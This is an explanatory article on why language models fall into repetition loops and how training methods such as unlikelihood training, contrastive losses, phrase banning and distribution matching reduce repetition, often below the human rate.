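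However, models amplify the repetition in their training data. In the Wikipedia test, human text had a seq-rep-2 of 0.036, while the ordinary model's greedy output had 0.47, about 13 times as much. The data alone cannot explain this difference, so decoding or the way the network learns must also contribute.

To find out what models gain from repeats, the researchers examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia articles. About half were grammatical, a quarter belonged to the topic, and a quarter were fixed phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence, the model's probability for the topic words dropped noticeably, while its probabilities for the other two kinds hardly changed. The network had learned to copy names and topic words from earlier in the text, which is a sensible way to predict an article. This probably explains much of why its perplexity worsened when the repeats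 were hidden. The hiding experiment therefore supports two explanations, because it left the data unchanged but weakened the network's tendency to copy.

Models trained on the same data can repeat themselves at different rates. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave 17 existing models two random tokens, took each model's most probable next token, and repeated this step with only the latest two tokens as input. She measured the share of 96 starts that ended in one token repeating forever. This share was 43% for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, although both are transformers of similar size trained on a public text collection called the Pile. Removing near-duplicates from the Pile made little difference to a larger Pythia model (46% before, 43% after), but the model trained on the reduced collection saw part of it more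 than once.

This is weaker evidence than a training experiment. The procedure ignores loops of two or more tokens, so a model with a score of zero may still loop. Vera Zúñiga also reports that putting nine tokens in front can completely change a model's result. But the evidence suggests that the training text and the number of parameters don't fully determine how much a model repeats itself.

### Errors in learning

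To find the missing cause of repetition, Pipis and colleagues looked at what networks fail to learn. They tested nine open reasoning models released in 2025 on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). For each problem, they collected 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response.

Their best evidence is that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A larger student, with 7 billion parameters, looped in 10%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, so the excess must come from errors in what the student learned. Repetition in the training text alone can't explain the excess, because the teacher that wrote the text rarely loops.

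The difficulty of a problem also affects how often models loop. The researchers ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models were exceptions and looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating lines that announced it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

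It isn't obvious why a learning error should favor repetition over some other kind of bad text. Their Proposition 3.1 gives one reason. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes a useful new step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. The useful step is different in each of five equally common situations, and the student can't tell the situations apart. It therefore has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for restating and $q_1,\dots,q_5$ for the five new steps. Its average loss is

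$$\ell=-0.3\log q_0-\frac{0.7}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log q_i$$

The weights in front of the logarithms (0.3 once and 0.14 five times) sum to one. A loss of this form is smallest when each probability equals its weight, so the student learns $q_0=0.3$ and $q_i=0.14$. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, although the useful step has a true probability of 0.7 in each of the five situations. In general, if the teacher restates with probability $p$ and the student confuses $n$ steps, restating keeps its probability $p$ and each new step gets $(1-p)/n$. Three confusable steps would be enough for greedy decoding to restate here, since each would get only 0.7/3, or about 0.23. After the restatement, the student's options have the same probabilities as before, so greedy decoding restates the fact again.

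This student restates a fact 30% of the time under pure sampling, just like its teacher. The same learning error therefore produces endless repetition under greedy decoding and a normal amount under sampling, as seen in GPT-2. The proposition also partly supports the argument of Welleck and colleagues, because maximum likelihood training rewards hedging between the five steps. However, the student has to hedge only because it cannot tell the situations apart.

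To check whether real networks do this, the researchers trained small transformers on a puzzle. A start point leads to a hub, five paths lead out from the hub, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, and choosing the right path at the hub is hard. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often shuttled between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal in only 5% of puzzles, when picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. Shorter paths made the choice learnable, and the loops disappeared. (These are corrected figures. An error in how the first version of the study handled padding had affected the puzzle results.)

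Something similar happens in a real solution. OpenThinker3-1.5B, working on a problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words, got stuck repeating that the letters in a word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from the teacher and the student at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's contained a key insight.

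Pipis and colleagues found a different kind of error in a version of the puzzle with no hard choice. Each training walk took one of the five paths at random, returned to the start if it was wrong, and tried again. A network that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network was slightly off, giving for example 0.25 to one path and 0.15 to another, and its errors tended to be in the same direction each time it came back to the hub. The most probable path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable path, so the model kept going down the same wrong path and reached the goal in only 44% of puzzles.

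The model's second most likely choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never picks that choice, so the model was probably not just copying what it had picked before. Changing the training walks slightly, so that paths already tried became less likely, removed the greedy loops.

Raising the temperature nearly solved the puzzle with small, persistent errors. Success rose to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the model's walks were as long as the training walks. In the puzzle with the hard choice, a higher temperature stopped the looping, but the model still didn't know which path to take. Even after training on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths, it needed 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The OpenThinker3 students also stop looping at high temperatures, but their answers remain much longer than their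 teacher's. A model can therefore have a low loop rate at the recommended temperature and still take many unnecessary steps.

### The feedback loop

Learning errors can start a loop, which then reinforces itself. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) showed that the more often a sentence has occurred in the context, the more likely the model is to write it again. The effect is stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the ones greedy decoding produces.

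Chen and Wang measured this feedback in eleven open models by feeding each one sentences from Wikipedia, repeated up to 200 times, and recording the probability of the token that would continue the loop. The probability rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. After 200 repetitions, the typical odds in favor of continuing were about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and tens of millions to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

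A loop continues only if the model samples every token of the repeated phrase again. If the phrase has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the chance of another complete copy is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. At 0.99 per token it is 90%, and at 0.999 it is 99%. Under pure sampling, the model can always leave the loop, but the text may reach its length limit first. This happened in 24 of 360 structured outputs that Chen and Wang sampled from Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed, and in none from Llama-3.1-8B. The decoding method did not alter Qwen3-4B's learned probabilities, so those probabilities alone produced the loops on these prompts. GPT-2's near-human loop rate under pure sampling therefore does not hold for all models.

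Another puzzle experiment by Pipis and colleagues suggests where the feedback comes from. In the version with the hard choice and some exploration of wrong paths, the probability of going back to the start stayed roughly constant however often the model had done it. When one training example in a thousand was replaced with an endless loop between the start and the hub, the probability rose toward 1 as the model repeated itself. This supports the data explanation, though average repetition rates would not reveal such a small amount of repetitive data. Song choruses, logs and templates could have the same effect in real training text. When a line has already appeared ten times on a web page, an eleventh is quite likely, so a model that predicts one may be right about human text.

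Attention heads, the parts of the network that look back at earlier tokens, seem to do much of the copying. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. After "the cat sat on the mat and the cat", such a head makes "sat" more likely. This helps the model follow examples in a prompt. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one theory that loops arise when induction heads dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads.

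Researchers have also found "repetition neurons", individual units that become active when text repeats. The survey reports that those in the middle layers tend to detect the pattern, while those in the top layers push the model to copy it. Switching these neurons off substantially reduces repetition, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), so they help cause it. Conversely, *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found that activating internal features linked to repetition made models repeat more, with a larger effect in GPT-2 Small than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. It is less clear how the neurons relate to induction heads. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that the two were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but found no strong match in Pythia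 or LLaMA.

Copying heads may take over loops that something else has started. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human sentences, and 82% of its greedy continuations became repetitive. They compared these spontaneous loops with identical loops induced by putting the repeated phrase in the prompt twice. The phrase's probability started low and rose quickly in the induced loops, but it was high from the first cycle in the spontaneous ones, where many heads each contributed a little. Two heads that promoted copying in both cases reached full strength in the spontaneous loops only after the phrase had occurred twice. However, the spontaneous prompts were chosen because they led to loops, which may explain some of the high initial probability.

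### Loops in recent reasoning models

LoopBench, a test from January 2026, is designed to provoke loops. Duan, Pang and colleagues used GPT-5 to write its 700 problems for *Circular Reasoning* (2026), with 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are puzzles with many steps that depend on each other, such as the Tower of Hanoi or working out who in a circle of people is lying. *Circular Reasoning* distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat.

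The table gives the percentage of problems on which some of the open models looped.

| Model | Numerical, temperature 0.6 | Numerical, temperature 1 | Statement, temperature 0.6 | Statement, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 14.9 | 44.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 11.4 | 36.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 18.0 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
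| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8 | 38.9 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8 | 18.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Closed models looped less, but they ran on their makers' default settings, so the comparison is not exact. With reasoning switched on, the combined rate was about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, 15% for Qwen-Plus and 16% for Doubao 1.6. Most of these loops were numerical. These problems are much more likely to cause loops than ordinary hard problems. On AIME 2025, no model looped on more than 10% of problems at the same settings.

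Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size or whether it learned from a teacher, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' results, statement loops became less common as size increased in both families for which they tested three sizes of reasoning model at a temperature of 0.6. The rate fell from 45% to 37% to 36% in one family and from 10% to 5% to 4% in the other. Statement loops are also rare in models without reasoning training. These results fit the idea that models learn from reasoning texts to restate and start over, and that weaker learners do so too often. Numerical loops show no such pattern, and in Qwen3 they became more common with size.

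Some of the numerical loops may not be errors. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would be counted as looping. It's unclear how many problems have this flaw, but it could be one reason numerical loops persist at a temperature of 1. The sampling settings may be another, because the researchers still used nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$, which can make a loop inescapable, along with top-k sampling and a mild repetition penalty. The result therefore doesn't show how often these models would loop under pure sampling.

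The study also recorded what happens inside two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, when a loop begins. Their entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, suddenly drops to almost zero. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the internal activations for a given token also become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Both models attend mostly to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, so once the recent tokens are all repeats, little else influences the next token. These observations support the explanation that the feedback loop keeps the repetition going.

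Statement loops start before the text repeats word for word. The model typically first goes over the same ideas in different sentences, many beginning with "But" or "Wait". In eight models, a monitor that read the internal activations warned of 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average at least 1,300 tokens before the exact repetition began, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. The model is usually stuck on the problem well before any phrase recurs, which errors in learning explain more easily than feedback from repeated text does.

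The closed models in LoopBench date from 2025, and Google and Anthropic have since replaced theirs with newer generations. There is little evidence on newer models. In October 2026, Chen and Wang tested the more recent open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B along with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found loops in 13% of 1,780 generations with the recommended settings, but that figure combines all three models, and many of the prompts asked for structured output, where loops are most common. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that loops are now most visible in long chats, in small models that people run on their own computers, and in models whose parameters have been rounded to save memory.

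## What happens when a model is trained to avoid repetition?

In *Neural Text Generation With Unlikelihood Training* (ICLR 2020), Welleck and colleagues attributed repetition to maximum likelihood training, which rewards the word the writer chose and treats all other words alike, whether or not they would repeat something. Their method, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for giving probability to words that have already appeared. Other researchers have since used similar penalties against loops in reasoning models and overused phrases in stories. These penalties reduce repetition, but most push it towards zero rather than towards the human rate.

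### How the penalty works

At each position $t$ in a training text, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-P_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The first term is the ordinary loss. The set $C_t$ contains every token that has already occurred in the text, except the one that the writer used next. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha=0$ gives back ordinary training.

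Suppose a text reads "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on the", and the next word is "rug". Then $C_t$ contains "the", "cat", "sat", "on", "mat" and "and". With $\alpha=1$, if the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, the penalty for that word is $-\log 0.4$, or 0.92. At a probability of 0.1, the penalty would be only 0.11. If the writer had chosen "mat" again, "mat" would not be in the set. The penalty also falls on common words, because a word like "the" has nearly always occurred before. Welleck and colleagues welcomed this because their model overused common words.

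The gradient shows what one training step does. The network gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a single penalized token of probability $p_{\text{neg}}$, training pushes the score of token $i$ by

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{next word in the text:}\quad & 1-p_i\Big(1-\alpha\tfrac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}}\Big)\\
\text{penalized word:}\quad & -(1+\alpha)\,p_{\text{neg}}\\
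\text{any other word:}\quad & -p_i\Big(1-\alpha\tfrac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1-p_{\text{neg}}}\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here are the pushes for the cat example if "mat" is the only penalized word and the probabilities are those in the second column.

| Next word | Probability | Ordinary training | With the penalty, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rug (the writer's choice) | 0.1 | +0.90 | +1.05 |
| mat (penalized) | 0.6 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
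| all other words together | 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.15 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on "mat". It also reverses the push on all the other words, so even those that make no sense after "on the" rise. With $\alpha=1$, this reversal happens whenever the penalized word has a probability above one half. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues criticize this side effect in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022). They also point out that the penalized words affect one another. If "mat" had a probability of 0.8, the formula for several penalized words would raise "cat", even if "cat" was also penalized.

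This version of the penalty still applies only to human text, which seldom contains loops. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level penalty on the model's own output. The model reads 50 tokens of an article and writes 100 more with greedy decoding. For every token that belongs to a repeat of an earlier four-gram, training then lowers the token's probability by minimizing $-\log(1-P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}))$. Because this loss contains no example of what to write instead, about half of the updates use the earlier loss on human text. The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the main training.

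### Results on Wikipedia articles

The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on WikiText-103 and had it continue articles it had not seen. The next table shows the results with greedy decoding and beam search of width 10.

| Training | Seq-rep-4, greedy | Seq-rep-4, beam | Different tokens, greedy | Different tokens, beam | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.442 | 0.523 | 10,800 | 9,500 | 25.64 |
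| Token penalty | 0.283 | 0.336 | 13,200 | 11,700 | 26.91 |
| Sequence penalty | 0.137 | 0.019 | 13,100 | 18,300 | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 0.058 | 0.013 | 15,400 | 19,100 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 0.006 | 19,800 | 19,800 | – |

Welleck and colleagues report a 97% reduction in repetition, from 0.442 with greedy decoding before the change in training to 0.013 with beam search after it. The reduction is 87% with greedy decoding both times and about 97.5% with beam search both times, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of decoding method. Beam search went from being the more repetitive method to the less repetitive one, probably because searching for the most probable text no longer leads to a loop.

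The model's predictions on human text changed much less. The share of top predictions that repeated one of the last 128 tokens fell from 63% to 56% with both penalties, still above the 49% for human text. With the sequence penalty alone, the share was 61%, although that model looped far less than the ordinary one. A small change in the probabilities seems to be enough to keep many loops from starting or continuing.

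Penalizing randomly chosen tokens can also reduce repetition, though less than targeting repeats. In a side experiment, the researchers penalized a random 10% of the tokens in the model's own continuations. On the validation articles, this cut greedy seq-rep-4 from 0.429 to 0.253, compared with 0.130 when they targeted repeated four-grams. The greedy output was so repetitive that the random penalty often fell on repeated tokens anyway. Penalizing 90% of the tokens gave no improvement under greedy decoding.

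The method also worked on an existing model, a medium-sized GPT-2. Fine-tuning with the sequence penalty lowered seq-rep-4 from 0.506 to 0.042, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles lowered it only to 0.460. Welleck and colleagues write that the method maintained the quality of the language model. Its perplexity of 18.49 was better than the original GPT-2's but worse than the 15.82 from ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty reduced the benefit of training on Wikipedia.

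Crowdworkers then saw the beginning of a passage with two continuations and picked the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary model in 41 of 50 comparisons (82%). Both models used beam search, so about half of the four-grams in the ordinary model's text were duplicates. The ordinary model was a much stronger opponent with nucleus sampling. The model with both penalties beat it in 47 of 80 comparisons (59%), a margin that chance could easily produce. Other language researchers, who did not know which model wrote which text, preferred the model with both penalties to nucleus sampling in 30 of 36 comparisons (83%). Human continuations beat it in 46 of 72.

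The way workers were screened may have helped the new model. Their answers counted only if they had chosen a human passage over a greedy one in two control questions and had given reasons for most of their choices. Since 63% of workers failed at least one of these checks, those who passed may have been unusually sensitive to repetition.

### What the penalty aims at

Ordinary training has a useful property: with enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human ones. The penalty removes this property, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose only two words could come next, one that has already appeared and one that has not, and people choose the repeat with probability $q$. If the model gives the repeat a probability of $p$, its average loss is

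$$-q\log p-(1+\alpha)(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The factor $1+\alpha$ is there because, whenever the writer picks the new word, the model pays the ordinary loss and then the penalty for the probability it gave to the repeat. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of $p$:

$$p=\frac{q}{q+(1+\alpha)(1-q)}$$

With $\alpha=0$, this equals $q$, the human rate. With $\alpha=1$ and $q=0.49$, as in the Wikipedia articles, it equals $0.49/1.51$, or about 0.32. A model that fully minimized this loss would therefore repeat words about a third less often than people do.

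This is a worked example, not a measurement. It assumes unlimited data, a network that can set each probability freely, and only one possible repeat. Real texts offer many possible repeats, but the model's repeat rate would still be below the human rate. If the 49% is spread evenly over a very large number of earlier words, the same method gives a repeat rate of $1-\sqrt{0.51}$, or about 0.29.

When Welleck and colleagues drew each next-token prediction by nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$, 46% of the ordinary model's predictions were repeats, slightly below the 49% in human text. Training with the token penalty lowered the share to 38%, further from the human rate.

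The sequence penalty's loss is lowest when every repeated four-gram has zero probability, even a film title that an article about the film has to mention several times. Only the other half of the updates, which use human text, counteract this. Under nucleus sampling, the model trained with both penalties had a seq-rep-4 of 0.0007, far below the 0.006 of human text. Its continuations contained 32,400 different tokens. The ordinary model's contained 26,900, already more than the 19,800 in human text, so the training moved the vocabulary further from the human value.

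The penalty can still be useful. As the coin example showed, greedy decoding and beam search can produce unnatural passages even from a perfect model. A developer who has to use one of these methods, for example because users need the same answer every time, may reasonably distort the probabilities to suit it. In that case the text that readers see is what matters, and they strongly preferred the text from the model trained with the penalty. The overshoot under sampling is also small in absolute terms, and few readers would notice it. Human passages of 100 tokens contain about 0.6 duplicate four-grams on average, and the model's contained 0.07.

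The case is weaker for a developer who is free to sample. Nucleus sampling alone, without any new training, brought seq-rep-4 down to 0.015.

### Less repetition within texts, more between them

In the University of Melbourne master's thesis *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, Nguyen (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the Harry Potter novels with ordinary training and with unlikelihood training. The models then continued 6,220 passages from the books.

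| Training, with greedy decoding | Seq-rep-4 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.584 | 0.65 |
| Unlikelihood, one pass through the books | 0.004 | 0.78 |
| Human text | 0.007 | – |

The model trained to avoid repetition almost stopped repeating itself within a passage, but its passages became more alike. Whatever the opening, the story tended to drift to the Ministry of Magic or to getting back to Hogwarts. A penalty on repeats within a passage doesn't penalize reusing a phrase from the previous passage. The ordinary model was trained for four passes through the books and the other model for only one, so the shorter training may account for some of the difference.

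After four passes of unlikelihood training, a sample continuation began sensibly and then turned into strings such as "Patronuses Curse Curse Patron-Blood", although the model's seq-rep-4 was still only 0.011. Nguyen concludes that the method is hard to train. A high learning rate may be part of the reason. Jiang and colleagues also found ungrammatical repetition when they applied unlikelihood training to GPT-2 Small, until they reduced the learning rate to a thousandth of Nguyen's.

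Nguyen also compared the models over a range of sampling settings, measuring quality by overlap with the novels and variety by self-BLEU. No training method was clearly better than the others. The ordinary model with top-k sampling at $k=200$ had a seq-rep-4 of 0.007, the same as for human text.

### Contrastive and reinforcement learning penalties

Jiang and colleagues designed their own loss to avoid the side effects of unlikelihood training. It compares the score $a$ of the correct next token with the scores of recent tokens:

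$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\in S_t}e^{\,a_c-a_{x_t}}\Big)$$

The set $S_t$ holds the last 60 tokens, again without the correct one. This contrastive token loss is high when a recent token scores close to the correct token or above it. Unrelated words don't appear in the formula, so the loss doesn't change their scores. But adding it to the ordinary loss also doesn't train the model to repeat at the human rate. With only two possible words, the contrastive token loss reduces to $-\log(1-p)$, which is the unlikelihood penalty with $\alpha=1$, so the probability of the repeat that minimizes the combined loss is again 0.32.

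When Jiang and colleagues tested their model on Wikipedia articles with greedy decoding, 0.80% of the four-grams in its text were repeats, compared with 51% for ordinary GPT-2, 14% for their version of unlikelihood training and 1.14% for people. They describe this as outperforming humans, although it means the model repeated itself less than people did. Human judges saw no clear difference in repetition between the model's text and human text. The judges still preferred the human text overall, by 67% to 27%, and rated it much better for coherence and fluency.

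Lagutin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more probable. Their score was one minus seq-rep-4, so a passage with no repeated four-grams got the highest reward. Combined with unlikelihood training, this reduced the seq-rep-4 of a small GPT-2 with greedy decoding from 0.056 to as low as 0.005. That is about the human value for these articles, but text with even less repetition would have received a higher reward.

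### Loops in reasoning models and agents

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models mathematics and other subjects where software can check the answer. Repetition can ruin this training. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions with a reward that also depended on answer length. Without a penalty on repeated n-grams, the model filled its budget of 1,024 tokens with loops, and its average accuracy was 13%. With the penalty, it was 56%. Models from the Qwen-2.5 family did not need the penalty. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) also found that a repetition penalty made training more stable on competition mathematics. Its penalty increases when repetition starts earlier in the answer.

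A repetition penalty can allow some repetition instead of pushing it towards zero. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalizes the model only when the share of repeated n-grams exceeds a threshold, and the penalty grows as the share rises further. Below the threshold, the model can repeat a formula or a variable name without penalty. If the threshold is at or above the normal rate for such texts, this design mostly avoids pushing repetition below that rate.

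*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original unlikelihood loss but applies it more narrowly, in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers collected the models' own answers to mathematics problems, looked for segments that occurred at least three times, and used the third occurrence to locate the text to penalize. The penalty applies only after the text that led to the loop, so the model can still use the same words elsewhere. They combined it with a new loss that teaches the model when to stop and when to keep working. Together, the two losses raised average accuracy on competition problems by 4.8, 3.7 and 1.3 percentage points, with the largest gain for the smallest model. These results don't show how much the repetition penalty contributed on its own.

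Agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, can get stuck repeating an action. In *DeLoop* (2026), a reinforcement learning penalty on each repeated action reduced the share of Qwen3-8B runs that looped from 57% to 15%. The paper's own method, which uses the repeated actions as a training signal, reduced it to 6%.

Changing the decoding method takes less compute than training, but it can do more damage. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a decoding rule that penalizes tokens that would extend a repeated phrase, with a larger penalty for longer phrases, lowered accuracy on reasoning problems by up to 14.2 points. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a strong penalty on all repeated tokens left a model unable to program reliably. In 22 of 30 attempts at one task, it ran to the length limit and its code became increasingly garbled. Programs have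 to reuse the same names and symbols, and a rule that only counts repeats penalizes this reuse as if it were a loop.

### Training out overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds phrases a model reuses across stories and trains the model to avoid them. It divides the frequency of each word or phrase in the model's stories by its frequency in human text. In 2,000 stories from Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as frequent as in the human reference, and the words "heart hammered ribs" (with small words such as "against" removed) were 1,192 times as frequent. The ratios for single words are based on a general frequency list rather than a collection of fiction, so they are probably too high for storytelling words such as "shimmered".

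The system puts the most overused items on a ban list. While the model writes, software checks for them. When one appears, the software goes back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and samples again. This removes the phrases but slows generation by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. Paech and colleagues therefore turn each correction into a training example. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the model learns to prefer "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" or "Isolde" to "Elara". The training signal stops once an alternative scores higher than the banned token by a fixed margin, and further terms in the loss keep all token scores close to their original values.

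They compared this method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model to prefer one text to another. Language models, not people, judged the writing's quality.

| Gemma 3 12B | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality (0–100) | Lexical diversity (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
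| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Without adequate safeguards, training against one kind of repetition can produce another. When the researchers effectively disabled the margin, the training removed 98% of the banned phrases, but writing quality fell to 19.6 and the output degraded into repetitions of single words.

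The method could overshoot on phrases that a model overuses only modestly. It uses human text to choose which phrases to suppress, but the training sets no target frequency for them, and Paech and colleagues consider it best to suppress them as much as possible in ordinary writing. If training removed exactly 90% of the uses of every item, "Elara" would still be thousands of times too frequent, while anything that the model had overused less than tenfold would become rarer than in human text. The sentence pattern "It's not X, it's Y" is modestly overused, at up to 6.3 times the human rate. When the pattern was banned during generation, Qwen3-4B never used it, although human writers sometimes do. Even so, retraining brought Gemma closer to human writing overall. In a comparison of the most overrepresented words and phrases, it was nearer to human authors than any other model tested.

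Some benchmarks can't detect when a model uses stock phrases less often than people do. For each stock phrase, Roongta and colleagues give a model a score of 0 if it uses the phrase no more often than people do and 100 if it uses it at least three times as often. A model that never uses a phrase therefore gets the same score as one that uses it as often as people do.

Banning what a model overuses can also lead it to overuse something else. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. When the prompt listed names to avoid, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of characters with names found in civil registries fell by more than half. These bans were prompt instructions, not training, so retrained models may behave differently. But Paech and colleagues run their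 search for overused phrases at least twice to catch new ones that emerge after the first ban.

Changing the training data offers finer control. The open model Tülu 3 tends to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part mathematics questions, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced this habit to a set of examples used in fine-tuning. When the researchers deleted the phrase from all the examples, the trained model never used it. If they deleted it from only some, how often the model used it depended on the mix of examples with and without the phrase. A developer could in principle choose a mix that makes a model use a phrase as often as people do, instead of never.

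## Why and how are models trained to match the distribution of human text?

Nobody could adjust the training data separately for every word, phrase and sentence pattern in a language, so some researchers train models to match the whole distribution of human text. A model that produced every possible text as often as people do in the same setting would also use each word, phrase and pattern as often as people do, apart from chance variation between samples.

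### The case for the target

Training a model to match human text requires only examples of what people wrote, not a definition of good writing. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs a score for each text, and software can check a sum or run a program but can't check whether a story is good. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) says that for open-ended tasks, a score may be unavailable, noisy or at odds with what the developer wants.

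Training a model to match the human distribution can also replace separate penalties for individual faults. *MixCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes its training method as having the same goal as unlikelihood training, but without targeting a particular fault such as repetition. If a model's texts followed the human distribution, their seq-rep-4, Zipf coefficient and self-BLEU would all match the human values, as would any other measure.

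People sometimes repeat themselves, so a model that never does can't match human text. With nucleus sampling, the model that Welleck and colleagues trained with both penalties repeated itself less than people do. That result is nearly perfect if the goal is to minimize repetition, but it is an error when the goal is to match human text.

Supporters also want models to keep producing many different acceptable answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of writing stories, proposing hypotheses and producing synthetic data, where thousands of answers may be valid and a user may want many of them. Training that scores each answer separately doesn't reward variety. If one story scores 9.1 and a thousand others score 9.0, a model gets the highest average score by always writing the story that scores 9.1.

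Sorensen and colleagues distinguish two goals, both of which are needed to match the human distribution. Coverage means that every valid answer can occur, and distributional alignment means that each occurs at the right rate. Suppose 70% of a population holds the first of four opinions and 10% holds each of the other three. A simulated respondent that picks each opinion with equal probability covers all four but misrepresents how common they are.

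### What ordinary training already does

Maximum likelihood training already works towards this target. The usual measure of how badly a model distribution $Q$ stands in for the human distribution $P$ is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)-H(P)$$

The sum runs over all possible texts $x$. Maximum likelihood training reduces the term $-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)$, which is the model's average loss on human text. The entropy of human text, $H(P)$, doesn't depend on the model, so reducing the loss reduces the divergence by the same amount. The divergence is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$.

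In practice, developers have a finite collection of texts instead of $P$. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity with the collection's frequencies in place of the human probabilities. A model that only stores the training texts would then reach the exact minimum, so developers check the network on texts they kept out of training.

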